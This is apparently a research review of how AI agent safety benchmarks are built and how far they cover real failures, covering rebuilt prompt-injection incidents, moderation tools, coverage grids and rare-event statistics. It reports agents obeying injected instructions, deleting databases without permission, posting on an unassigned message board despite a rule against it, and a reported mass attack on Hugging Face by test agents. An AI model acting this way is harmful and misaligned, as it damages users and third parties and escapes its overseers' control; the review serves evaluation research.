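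Lost details can make models look safer than they are. Twelve replications rebuild published prompt injection attacks on real products, and in the main runs they led to harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. Some of the attack reports had left out a detail of the product, such as whether it displays images in the agent's replies. This matters because images can carry data to an attacker. The researchers later reran eight of the attacks, restoring such details where they were missing. Five of the eight worked on an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, and between zero and four worked on each of the five current models. The missing details therefore partly explain the near-zero rate in the main runs.

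This also affects one of the project's main findings, that all five models did more harm in replications without an attacker than in those with injected instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in 26% of runs without an attacker and in none of the 138 runs with injected instructions. A few missing details probably widened the gap, but it is too large for them to explain all of it.

Two builders who read the same record may fill its gaps differently. The researchers had GPT-5.6-sol rebuild 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, then ran Gemini 3.5 Flash on both sets. The harm rates were close, at 11 of 30 runs for the new set and 11 of 33 for the old. But the two sets agreed on whether an incident repeated in only 6 of the 11 cases, about as often as coin tosses would. Some of the disagreement is chance, since each version had only three runs. Even so, the average over many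 rebuilt incidents looks more trustworthy than the result for any one of them.

### One agent loop for many products

The original incidents involved coding tools, browsers, email assistants and cryptocurrency wallets from many companies. ROGUE-AI uses a single program to run all the tests. The program gives the model a system prompt, a task and a list of tools, and the model replies with one action at a time. Some of the tools are real, such as the command line in the Replit test, and others are simulated.

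To find out how much this matters, the researchers ran ten of the replications, all involving destructive actions, in two products that people use. GPT-5.6-sol caused harm in 3 of 30 runs in OpenAI's Codex CLI and in 3 of 30 in the researchers' own loop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 3 of 30 runs in Claude Code and in 4 of 30 in the loop. The difference came from the Replit case, where the model deleted the records once in the loop but stopped to ask for permission in Claude Code.

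These figures are reassuring, but less so than they first appear. All the harm in the products came from a single replication, in which the agent copies files that are only placeholders for documents stored online and then deletes the originals. The other nine produced no harm in either product, so most of the agreement consists of zeros. The researchers also switched off the products' approval prompts, which would have let a user stop a deletion. The comparison leaves out browsers, email assistants and wallets.

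### The Hugging Face incident

Some incidents are too large to rebuild, or depend on systems that outsiders cannot copy. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

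These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research institute that tests AI models. Two METR staff members and a contractor worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, and their access was limited. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers conducting a thorough inquiry to be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts or rebuild the environments, interview staff and search the training data.

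The ROGUE-AI researchers had none of this access and rebuilt only the first step, in which agents began to coordinate on a channel nobody had assigned them. They gave tasks to 70 agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5, each in its own container. Half could not finish because another agent had a key they needed. One line in a configuration file listed a message board, and 11 of the 35 stuck agents posted requests for help there, the first about a minute after the start. In the control, the same line listed a read-only service instead, and none of the 70 agents posted on the board, although it was still running.

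That is good evidence that listing a shared board can be enough to start agents posting. But the replication fell well short of what happened in July. No agent that held a key opened the board, so the requests went unanswered and no key changed hands. The researchers also tried a rule against messaging other workers, and 39 of 50 stuck agents posted anyway. Those runs can't show how much difference the rule made, because they also included a sentence about scoring that the incident reports lack.

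The attack depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, which an offline test cannot recreate. If a benchmark listed "the Hugging Face incident" among its cases, a reader might take a pass as evidence that a model would not attack another company, even though this case gives the model no opportunity to do so.

### Replaying the original words

Another approach is to keep the incident exactly as it happened and test whether moderation tools, which scan messages for harmful content, would have caught it. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with real chatbot failures in *RealHarm*. They reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 for which all or much of the conversation was public. In one, Meta's BlenderBot calls a Dutch politician a terrorist. They also wrote a corrected version of each conversation to see how often the tools raise false alarms.

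They tested ten moderation systems and three general-purpose language models instructed to act as moderators. The results varied widely.

| Moderator | Harmful conversations flagged (of 68) | Corrected conversations flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LangChain evaluator | 47 | 8 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 61 | 5 |

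Of the ten systems, LLM Guard caught the most incidents, but it also flagged about half of the harmless conversations. The paper reports LLM Guard's false positive rate as 40%, but that figure is the share of its alarms that were false. Much of what the tools missed was probably impossible for them to detect. More than a third of the incidents involve false information, and a filter without access to the facts cannot distinguish a false answer from a true one.

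Some caution is warranted in interpreting GPT-4o's score because the model had help that the ten systems did not. Its instructions included the hazard categories that Le Jeune and colleagues had derived from these same incidents, and it had written the first drafts of the corrected conversations.

RealHarm avoids most of the guesswork in ROGUE-AI because nobody has to invent a system prompt or a path to the harm. But the chatbot's answers are fixed, so the test cannot show whether a current chatbot would make the same mistake or what caused it. The method also works only for failures that fit in a transcript, and only when someone published that transcript. Le Jeune and colleagues warn that their collection "should not be treated as a quantitative benchmark" because it is small and consists of public cases.

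### Do the models already know the incidents?

Tests built from public incidents can also overstate a model's safety, because the web text used to train language models may include news stories about those incidents. A model trained on news stories about the Replit deletion might avoid that mistake and still make a similar one in an unfamiliar setting. It might also recognise the case as a test and behave more carefully than usual.

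The ROGUE-AI researchers checked whether models recognized the incidents by showing three models the opening of each replication and asking which incident it came from. The models named the right one for only 12 of the 108 replications. Of those 12, 7 were supported or suggestive, compared with 48 of the other 96. If familiarity helped models avoid the harm, the 12 should have reproduced less often than the rest.

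This makes it unlikely that models widely recognised the tests, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. With only 12 recognised cases, the true share that reproduce could plausibly be from about 32% to 81%. A model can also learn from a story without being able to name it. Hundreds of articles advising developers to keep test and live databases apart could make an agent more careful in the Replit test, even if its training data never mentioned Lemkin. This learning would be a real improvement if it carried over to new situations, but the naming test does not show whether it does.

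The problem is likely to grow because the researchers have published their code, replications and session logs so that vendors can test new models. Developers may also use those files as training data, so a future model could have been trained on the test itself. Testers will need to repeat the check for each new model.

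## How much of the range of environments and mechanisms do benchmarks cover?

Even if every rebuilt incident were a faithful copy, a benchmark made from them could cover only a small part of what an agent meets in use. Measuring its coverage takes four steps:

1. Choose the features that matter, such as the kind of system, the trigger of the failure and how much the agent may do without asking.
2. List the possible values of each feature. Every combination of values is one cell of a grid.
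3. Place each test case in a cell.
4. Count the cells that have no case.

A small grid for Office-100 might have six environments (email, shared drive, database, web pages, payments and a second agent) and two triggers (an attacker or no attacker), which makes 12 cells. If all the benchmark's attacks arrive through web pages, and its ordinary tasks cover every environment except payments and the second agent, its cases fill five cells, for a coverage of 42%. If the grid left out payments and the second agent, the same 100 cases would have a coverage of 63%. A coverage figure is therefore of little use unless the grid is reported with it.

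### How fast the grid grows

Kumar and colleagues sort the Agent Incident Registry's records by 12 surfaces (kinds of system, such as a coding agent, browser agent or memory store), eight kinds of trigger and four levels of autonomy. The table below starts with those lists and adds three invented features: three levels of permission (read, write and delete), three lengths of task, and ten tools, each of which an agent may or may not have.

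| Features in the grid | Cells | Most that 100 cases can fill |
|---|---|---|
| Surface and trigger | 96 | 100% |
| + autonomy | 384 | 26% |
| + permissions | 1,152 | 9% |
| + task length | 3,456 | 3% |
| + ten optional tools | 3,538,944 | 0.003% |

Nobody needs to fill all these cells. Many are impossible or pointless, and software testers often settle for a set of tests in which every pair of values occurs together at least once. Here that takes at least 96 cases, one for each combination of the 12 surfaces and eight triggers, and the smaller features add few if any more. But such a set can miss failures that need three conditions at once. ROGUE-AI's version of the Replit deletion, for example, needed an agent that could run the automated tests, tests that recreated a table, and a shared database.

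A benchmark can cover nearly all combinations of its own categories and still be narrow. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes RedClaw-Bench, a set of 330 cases for agents that keep instructions and memories in files between sessions. The cases span nine categories of risk and 12 attack strategies, and they cover 100 of the 108 combinations, or 93%. If the benchmark's 25 scenarios are counted as a third feature, there are 2,700 combinations, and the 330 cases can cover at most 12% of them. Every case is also an attack, so the benchmark does not cover failures that happen without an attacker.

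Counting cells also treats them all as equally important. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual content accounts for 5.9% of queries and self-harm for 0.05%, according to Yu and colleagues. Omitting sexual content from a benchmark therefore leaves over 100 times as much real use untested as omitting self-harm, although a failure on self-harm may well do more damage.

### The audit of InjecAgent

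Kumar and colleagues tested their grid on InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark for indirect prompt injection. In each case, the agent uses a tool on the user's behalf, and the tool's response contains an attacker's instruction. The benchmark combines 17 such tools with 62 attacks, for a total of 1,054 cases.

Assigning these cases to the registry's 12 surfaces takes some judgment. They all run in one generic test program, so a literal classification would put them all under "agent framework" and cover 1 surface of the 12. Kumar and colleagues instead sorted the tools by the kind of product they would belong to in real use, which puts 434 cases under enterprise assistants, 434 under browser agents and 186 under coding agents, covering 3 surfaces.

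Since each tool appears with all 62 attacks, these totals come from sorting 17 tools into groups of seven, seven and three. Another browser tool would add 62 cases without increasing the benchmark's coverage. Every case has the same kind of trigger, so InjecAgent fills only three of the 96 cells in the grid that combines surfaces with triggers. Its coverage is 8%, 25% or 3%, depending on the grid and on how one places the cases.

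The registry contains 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which did real harm. InjecAgent includes no comparable cases. However, 44 of the 92 failures come from autonomous machines that use no generative AI, and in another ten the system itself did not take the action. A benchmark for language-model agents could be expected to include failures like the remaining 38.

InjecAgent tests one kind of attack by design, so its narrow coverage is not a fault. But a good score on it provides no evidence about whether an agent will run a destructive command or publish something nobody asked it to. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing for such failures by varying the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and its chances to recover, without adding hostile content. They also warn against using the number of records in each cell to decide which tests to build first, because those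 counts depend on what people publish.

Some benchmarks already cover failures that involve no attacker. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 596 records of agents working on harmless requests, averaging 24 steps each. It sorts the failures by which of five constraints the agent broke. The agent may have exceeded what the user authorised, relied on a tool or permission it lacked, invented a fact, skipped a necessary check or lost track of what it had done. In Office-100, sending the salary file without confirming the recipient would count as a skipped check.

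However, HINTBench fills these cells by testing whether a model can find the mistake in a finished record. This is useful for choosing a monitor but does not show how often agents make such mistakes. Most of the mistakes are also artificial, because the researchers made 400 of the 430 unsafe records by inserting errors into successful runs. They kept only records that all three reviewers accepted, and the reviewers disagreed on 331 of the 1,147 candidates, so the benchmark probably contains few borderline situations.

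### What 210 benchmarks look for

Yu and colleagues review safety benchmarks for all kinds of AI system. They sort the benchmarks using a grid from risk management, based on whether people are aware of the risks being tested and whether they understand them.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test familiar risks with fixed triggers, such as a set list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 look for new forms of a familiar risk, for instance by automatically altering prompts until one works. Five cover problems that machine-learning researchers have documented but safety researchers rarely study, such as the drop in a model's performance on data unlike its training data. Only two cover risks that nobody had foreseen.

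This imbalance is partly unavoidable. A fixed test case needs a rule for deciding whether harm occurred, and nobody can write a rule for a harm they have not thought of. The two exceptions worked differently. One had a language model write the tests, and the other let several agents interact and found that they copied one another. The count is therefore a better reason to use other methods alongside benchmarks than to expect fixed benchmarks to catch unforeseen harms.

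The review found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) are published with an explicit statement of their blind spots, such as the possibility that a model saw the test cases in training. This omission is hard to excuse, because stating blind spots requires no new tests and helps keep readers from treating a score as a complete safety assessment.

### Why several benchmarks can share one gap

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 agent benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. It recorded which of ten risks each benchmark tests, how realistic its environment is, which tools the agent gets and how the benchmark scores the agent.

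Few of the benchmarks use realistic environments. In 34 of the 40, the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated setting with real or simplified tools. Four use containers, which are sealed-off computers where the agent has real tools such as a command line. One uses live systems, and in the last a language model simulates the tools' responses. Only 13 of the 40 give the agent an open-ended set of tools or let it plan over long periods.

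Coverage looks better if we count the benchmarks for each risk, because nine of the ten risks have at least three dedicated benchmarks. But benchmarks on the same risk often share the same limits.

| Risk | Benchmarks devoted to it | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents working together | 9 | All use sandboxes and a fixed set of tools |
| Memory and stored information | 7 | None tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it shortens its context |
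| Autonomy and human control | 6 | All use sandboxes |
| Effects on the surroundings | 3 | Almost all the hazards are in simulated households |
| Robustness | 0 | Seven benchmarks for other risks touch on it |

Six of the seven memory benchmarks cover only attacks, such as planting false information in an agent's memory. An agent could pass all six and still forget what its user told it. This gap matters because the assistant that deleted more than 200 emails failed in this way.

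Robustness here means that an agent stays safe when someone rewords a request, its small errors do not grow into large ones, and it does not act on things it has made up. A benchmark that runs each case once, in one wording, cannot measure robustness. If the Office-100 agent passes a case when the user writes "clear out the old records" but fails when the user writes "tidy the database", the result depends on which wording the tester chose.

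Of the 40 benchmarks in the survey, 14 test dangers that arise without an attacker, either from the task itself or from the agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown. Another 17 rely on harmful requests or hostile content, and nine on interactions between agents. One author first judged which risks each benchmark covers, and the only systematic check came from language models that had access to those judgments. The individual entries are therefore less certain than the broad pattern.

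### Do simple environments make agents look safer?

Li and colleagues argue, mainly from a comparison of two benchmarks, that less realistic environments produce lower rates of unsafe behaviour. In OpenAgentSafety, where agents use real tools in containers, harmless requests led to unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of vulnerable tasks. In ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools' responses, the failure rate was 23.9%.

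This comparison is too uneven to support the claim. The 23.9% is the rate for the safest agent in ToolEmu, while the range from 50% to 86% covers both good and bad models. The higher figures also apply only to the tasks that OpenAgentSafety classifies as vulnerable. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, and their papers appeared two years apart and tested different models. Any of these differences could produce a gap this large.

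ToolEmu may overstate how dangerous agents are. Human reviewers confirmed only 68.8% of the failures it found as real risks. If that share holds for the safest agent, its true failure rate is closer to 16%.

The survey partly attributes the supposed effect to "security by incompetence", meaning that an agent seems safe because it can't carry out the attack. But that phrase comes from WASP, the one benchmark with live systems. Attacks in WASP partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but agents often failed to finish them. A realistic environment can be harder to work in, so it may reduce the harm that incompetent agents do instead of revealing more of it.

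Better evidence comes from the survey's own experiment, which tested the same 12 models on both AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Both benchmarks test indirect prompt injection, and the survey classes AgentDojo as more realistic. On average, attacks succeeded in 79% of AgentDojo cases and 4% of InjecAgent cases.

Some of the AgentDojo results look suspicious. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed the attacker every time in AgentDojo and never in InjecAgent. The survey calculates the AgentDojo figure as one minus a "security" score. If a high security score in the test software meant that the attack worked, those three models would have resisted every attack. The survey treats similar results across AgentDojo's workplaces as confirmation, but a reversed score would also produce them.

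The survey doesn't show whether this happened. Reversing the scores would lower the AgentDojo average to 21%, and eight of the 12 models would still do worse there than in InjecAgent, so the direction of the difference would probably stay the same. Its cause is less clear because the two benchmarks use different tasks and attacks. The survey also ran only the first 25 InjecAgent cases of each of two types, which may cover only a small part of the range in the full set of 1,054.

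Some simplified environments hide harm, and anyone can verify this. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) checks whether benchmark tools do what they report and confirms defects in four published benchmarks. It also describes MedAgentBench, in which agents work with simulated patient records. The agent can read the records, but when it tries to change one, the test program checks the format of the request and reports success without changing anything. The MedAgentBench paper discloses this simplification. An agent that ordered a drug twice would find no record of the first order, but a coverage grid would still list the benchmark under "can change patient records".

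### The harness and the evidence

A benchmark also covers the harness, or scaffold, which is the program around the model. A fair test of the harness's effect changes only the harness and keeps the model and tasks the same. *REDAgentBench* (2026), a blog article about a benchmark of the same name by Chen and colleagues, reports such a test. The benchmark has 1,661 attacks on agents that use services such as email, a browser and online banking.

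Agents using the same Qwen-plus model carried out the harmful action in 1,162 cases (about 70%) in a harness called Hermes and in 1,014 cases (about 61%) in Codex. With this many cases, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. ROGUE-AI found almost no difference between its own loop and two commercial products, but it had only 30 runs in each, too few to detect a gap of nine points. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional tasks, advises reading a score together with the harness, tools and budget that produced it.

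The measured harm rate also depends on what evidence the evaluator sees. In REDAgentBench, judging from the agent's transcript gave rates 7.7 to 11.7 percentage points lower than checking the actual state of the files and accounts. With an overall rate of about 66%, an evaluator who read only transcripts would have missed roughly one in six to eight harmful runs. TechInformed's *AI agents need security tests based on actions not answers* explains that a bad action can leave behind an altered record or a poisoned memory, whatever the agent writes in its reply.

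A benchmark that uses one harness and reads only transcripts therefore covers less than its list of tasks suggests. But these gaps may not carry over to ordinary use, because every REDAgentBench case is an attack. An accidental deletion may be easier to spot in a transcript than a theft that an attacker tried to disguise, or harder if the agent's messages don't mention what it deleted.

### The case for narrow benchmarks

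With a fixed number of test runs, covering more combinations of environment and mechanism leaves fewer runs for each. If a tester spreads 400 runs over 400 combinations, each gets one run, and a single clean run is compatible with almost any harm rate. Testing only 20 combinations would allow 20 runs each, and 20 clean runs make a harm rate above about 14% unlikely. RedClaw-Bench has about three cases for each combination it covers. If an agent passed all three, its harm rate on such cases could still be as high as 63%.

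Realistic tests also take longer to run. Li and colleagues report that a test takes about 15 minutes in ToolEmu, compared with about eight hours in a real sandbox. Tests on live systems are also hard to repeat because a website can change between runs, so two models may face different tests. These tests can also put outsiders at risk, as the attack on Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test showed.

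To test robustness, the survey recommends at least five wordings of each case, and at least ten sessions per agent to see whether safety declines over time. Doing both for every case would multiply the number of runs by at least 50. With a limited budget, a benchmark's designers would have to choose between testing many situations once and testing a few thoroughly.

These are good reasons to build narrow benchmarks. *Risky-Bench* (2026), for example, tests seven agents that help with everyday services, and attacks succeeded against them at rates between 25% and 60%. Someone who runs such a service can learn more from these results than from one or two cases in each of a hundred industries. A narrow benchmark still needs a name that fits its scope, and its makers still need to say what they left out.

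A tester can also run every cell once, then use the remaining runs on the cells where something went wrong. This is a reasonable way to find failures, but it leaves the other cells almost untested. Li and colleagues instead propose a common set of eight to ten benchmarks that together cover every risk. Each benchmark could stay narrow enough to repeat, but averaging their scores would not make sense because they measure different things and often rank the same models differently.

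## What can a test say about rare or unseen mechanisms?

An agent that passes every test may still do harm once in 10,000 tasks. A benchmark can miss that harm because the agent fails the relevant case so rarely that a few hundred runs show no failure, or because nobody has recorded the mechanism and so no case includes it. More runs help only with the first problem. For the second, incident records give a rough idea of how much is missing.

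### What a clean result rules out

Suppose an agent meets a known hazard, such as the shared database in the rebuilt Replit incident, in n independent runs and never does harm. If its true harm rate is p, the chance of that clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would have given a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

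(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula for n above 30. They were writing for fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* uses a slightly more cautious formula, the Wilson bound, which is 3.84/(n + 3.84) when there are zero harms.

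| Clean runs | Bound from 3/n | Wilson bound | Harms a day that 3/n allows at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20% | 20% | 200,000 |
| 30 | 10% | 11% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last column assumes that every use contains the hazard. If only one use in 1,000 does, the numbers are 1,000 times smaller. They are also upper limits, and the true number of harms could be zero. But an agent can pass 1,000 runs without a failure and still do a lot of harm. An agent that fails once in 10,000 attempts would pass all 1,000 about nine times in ten, and would then do harm about 100 times a day in use.

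The 20% bound for a typical ROGUE-AI replication comes from pooling 15 runs across five models, so it applies to their average. Each model had only three runs, which rule out very little for that model alone.

### How far a car must drive to prove itself

In the classic example of this kind, *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far autonomous cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. At that rate, the zero-failure formula gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

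The 275 million miles would also be enough only if nobody died during the test. By the same method, one death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. If the cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Measuring a lower death rate that precisely would take even longer. Injuries happen about 70 times as often as deaths, so an equivalent test with no injuries would take only about 4 million miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test drives alone cannot establish the cars' death rate before they go on sale.

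### A thousand runs of twenty cases

Agent tests can be far cheaper than test drives. Rerunning the ROGUE-AI replications on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47. A tester can therefore collect thousands of clean runs quickly, but mostly by repeating the same cases, which provides little evidence about other cases.

Suppose that 2% of the situations an agent meets in use contain a trap that always leads it to do harm, and that it does no harm in the rest. A tester picks 20 situations at random and runs each one 50 times. There is a 67% chance that none of the 20 contains the trap, in which case all 1,000 runs are clean. If the tester then puts n = 1,000 into the formula, they will conclude that the harm rate is below 0.3%, when it is 2%. The correct n is 20, which gives a bound of about 14%. If the tester had run 1,000 different situations once each, at least one would almost certainly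 have contained the trap.

Real agents are less predictable than this one, but they show a similar tendency. ROGUE-AI found that harm rates depend far more on the incident than on the model. Its researchers also stopped 208 harmful sessions just before the harmful step and had the same model choose that step again several times. They classed only 14 of the sessions as rare slips, in which the model usually chose something else. The sample favours frequent failures, since a mistake that happens once in 1,000 runs would seldom have appeared in the few runs each replication got. Still, the result suggests that many failures look rare because they happen in rare situations, and that an agent in such a situation will often fail.

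A clean record may also mean that harm is hard to cause in that case. The researchers told an inexpensive model to obey everything it read, then ran it on the replications. It did no harm in 44 of the 51 that had produced no harm in the main runs. More clean runs of those 44 would lower the 3/n bound but provide little evidence of how careful the agent is, at least until someone has read the logs to find out why even a model told to obey everything did no harm.

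### Making a rare failure common

Testers do not have to wait for a failure to occur at its natural rate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first show how many answers it can take to see one. They sent five openly available models 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, and at least one harmful reply to 74% when it answered each request 10,000 times. Some of that rise may come from mistakes by the judge model. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of the requests at least once even if every answer were harmless.

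Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an old technique for estimating rare events. They change the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers much more often, then collect answers from this altered version. They weight each answer by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the altered model's. Suppose half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those. The estimate for the original model is then 0.5/5,000, or one harmful answer in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to reach similar estimates. It requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers tested it only on single questions, which are much simpler than an agent's long sequence of actions.

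They then used it to test how much the result for one question reveals about close rewordings of it. They had another model reword each request 25 times, without designing the rewordings to trick the model being tested. For Phi-4, the probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million for a question about spreading xenophobia and 19% for its worst rewording. The smaller figure is rough, because 10,000 plain samples are too few to check it, but plain sampling did confirm that the worst rewordings produce harm after far fewer attempts. A model can therefore answer one wording of a question safely a million times and still often give harmful answers to another.

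### How many mechanisms are missing from the records?

If nobody has recorded a mechanism, no one can test for it, but it is possible to estimate how likely the next incident is to be of a new kind. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, takes one division:

chance that the next record is of a new class ≈ classes seen exactly once / number of records

It works because we can treat a record picked at random from the collection as if it were the last to arrive. That record would have been the first of its class exactly when it is the only record in that class.

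ROGUE-AI's catalogue sorts 199 incidents by ten settings, such as coding or browsing, and nine root causes, such as acting on the wrong target. Of the 90 possible combinations, or classes, 38 contain at least one incident. The largest class, prompt injection against coding agents, has 27 incidents, and the next two have 21 each. Six classes have two incidents each and 14 have only one, so the chance that the next incident belongs to a new class is about 14/199, or 7%.

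A companion formula called Chao1 estimates how many classes there are altogether. Its reasoning is that if many classes have turned up once and few have turned up twice, there are probably many more that have not turned up at all. It adds a term for the unseen classes to the number already seen:

38 + 14² / (2 × 6) ≈ 54

A version that corrects for small samples gives 38 + (14 × 13) / (2 × 7) = 51. So about 13 to 16 of the 52 empty cells probably represent failures that happen but are not yet in the catalogue. The ROGUE-AI paper does not include these estimates, which are calculated from its class sizes. Its researchers say only that 38 is a lower bound.

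The 7% is fairly good news for a benchmark that has cases from all 38 classes, as ROGUE-AI's replications do. Such a benchmark covers only 42% of the grid, but about 93% of the next incidents should fall into classes it already tests. The catalogue gained 136 incidents in the first ten months of 2026. At that pace, it would gain about one new class a month.

### How far to trust the 7%

Even if all the estimate's assumptions held, chance would still give it a 95% range of about 2% to 12%, because so few classes were seen once or twice. The estimate depends on three assumptions, and none of them holds fully.

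The formula treats the records as independent draws, but incidents tend to arrive in clusters. One researcher may try the same trick on several products, and one company may disclose several failures of its agents together. If the 199 incidents amounted to 100 independent discoveries and 14 classes still appeared once, the estimate would be 14%. The researchers also began with a separate search for each area of agent use, which has the opposite effect because it probably filled some of the rarer cells sooner than chance would have.

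It also assumes that the next incident comes from the same mix as the earlier ones, but incidents without an attacker make up a fast-growing share of the catalogue. As people give agents new kinds of work, new classes are likely to appear more often than one would expect from the older records so, considering this alone, 7% is probably too low.

The most important assumption is that the classes are fixed and the labels are correct. Classifying the same 199 incidents another way gives completely different answers.

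| How the incidents are sorted | Classes seen | Seen once | Estimated chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| By setting | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| By root cause | 9 | 1 | 0.5% |
| By setting and root cause | 38 | 14 | 7% |
| Every incident in a class of its own | 199 | 199 | 100% |

The first row does not show that agents will never cause harm in an eleventh setting. Labelling mistakes also affect the estimates, because a mislabelled record can easily end up alone in a cell. When another model relabelled the 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild, it chose a different root cause for 17 of them. If four of the 14 incidents that are alone in their class really belonged to larger classes, the chance of a new class would drop to 5% and the first Chao1 figure would drop from 54 to about 42.

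A fixed grid also cannot register a new kind of cause, however good the labelling is. A labeller whose list of causes predated prompt injection would have filed the first such attack under whichever cause seemed closest, and the count of new classes would have stayed at zero. The 7% measures the chance that a familiar cause turns up in a setting where nobody has recorded it, and it applies only to reported incidents.

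### One rare harm can outweigh all the others

Expected harm is the rate of each kind of harm multiplied by its severity, then added together. Suppose a firm's office agent can fail in three ways, with the invented rates and costs below.

| Failure | How often | Cost each time | Expected cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfiles a document | 1 task in 50 | $20 | $0.40 |
| Emails a file to the wrong person | 1 task in 1,000 | $500 | $0.50 |
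| Destroys the customer database | 1 task in 100,000 | $1,000,000 | $10.00 |

About one harm in 2,100 is a destroyed database, but destroyed databases account for 92% of the expected cost. A developer who halved the frequency of the first two failures would cut the harm rate almost in half but the expected cost by only 4%. Most benchmarks could not show the difference between these two reductions. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of 210 safety benchmarks (79%) use the share of passes and failures as their main or only measure.

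In 1,000 test runs, there is a 99% chance that the agent never destroys the database. The tester then estimates the expected cost at about $0.90 a task, when the true figure is $10.90. In the remaining 1% of cases, the agent destroys the database, usually once, and the estimate jumps to about $1,000. The estimates would average out to the true figure over many repeated tests, but each one is far too low or far too high.

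Using the more cautious 3/n bound instead would rule out almost any agent, because after 1,000 runs without a deletion the bound is 0.3%, which would mean an expected cost of $3,000 a task. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds can backfire when someone uses them in later decisions. The paper favours being "candid" over being "conservative", and recommends starting from a prior (a range of plausible rates, weighted by how likely each one is before the test) that includes everything already known. Priors meant to express ignorance are not much help here. Two standard ones give average rates of 0.1% and 0.05% after 1,000 clean runs, so choosing the first over the second doubles the expected cost. A firm that knew how often its employees and older agents had destroyed databases could choose a better prior, but there is no such history for a mechanism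 that nobody has seen.

The problem gets worse when severity has no obvious ceiling. If harms ten times as bad are only a fifth as common, each tenfold step up in severity adds twice as much expected harm as the step below it. Most of the expected harm then comes from events too rare to have appeared in any record, and the average harm per recorded incident tends to keep growing as the record gets longer.

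### Forecasting the worst case from the highest scores

A pass or a failure is a crude result, and a tester learns more by measuring how close the system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this with what they call the elicitation probability, the chance that a model responds to a given query with the harmful behaviour. Even if a model refuses all of 1,000 queries, some of them will have brought it closer to complying than others. The forecast has four steps:

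1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score higher than ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n. The score there, −(ln n + b)/a, is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

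For example, suppose one query in 100 has a p above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a p above 10⁻⁴. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent again. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a p of about 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹. A tester who collected one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would most likely have seen no harm.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help with making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of up to 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these results are for the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but leaves out every other way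 of giving the same help. The researchers also note that a line through ten points changes considerably depending on the test queries chosen, that they never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and that they assumed queries in use would resemble those in the test.

The method did much worse on messages from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, the worst of 2,050 prompts had a probability about 60 times the forecast, even though the forecast extrapolated only about eightfold from 250 prompts.

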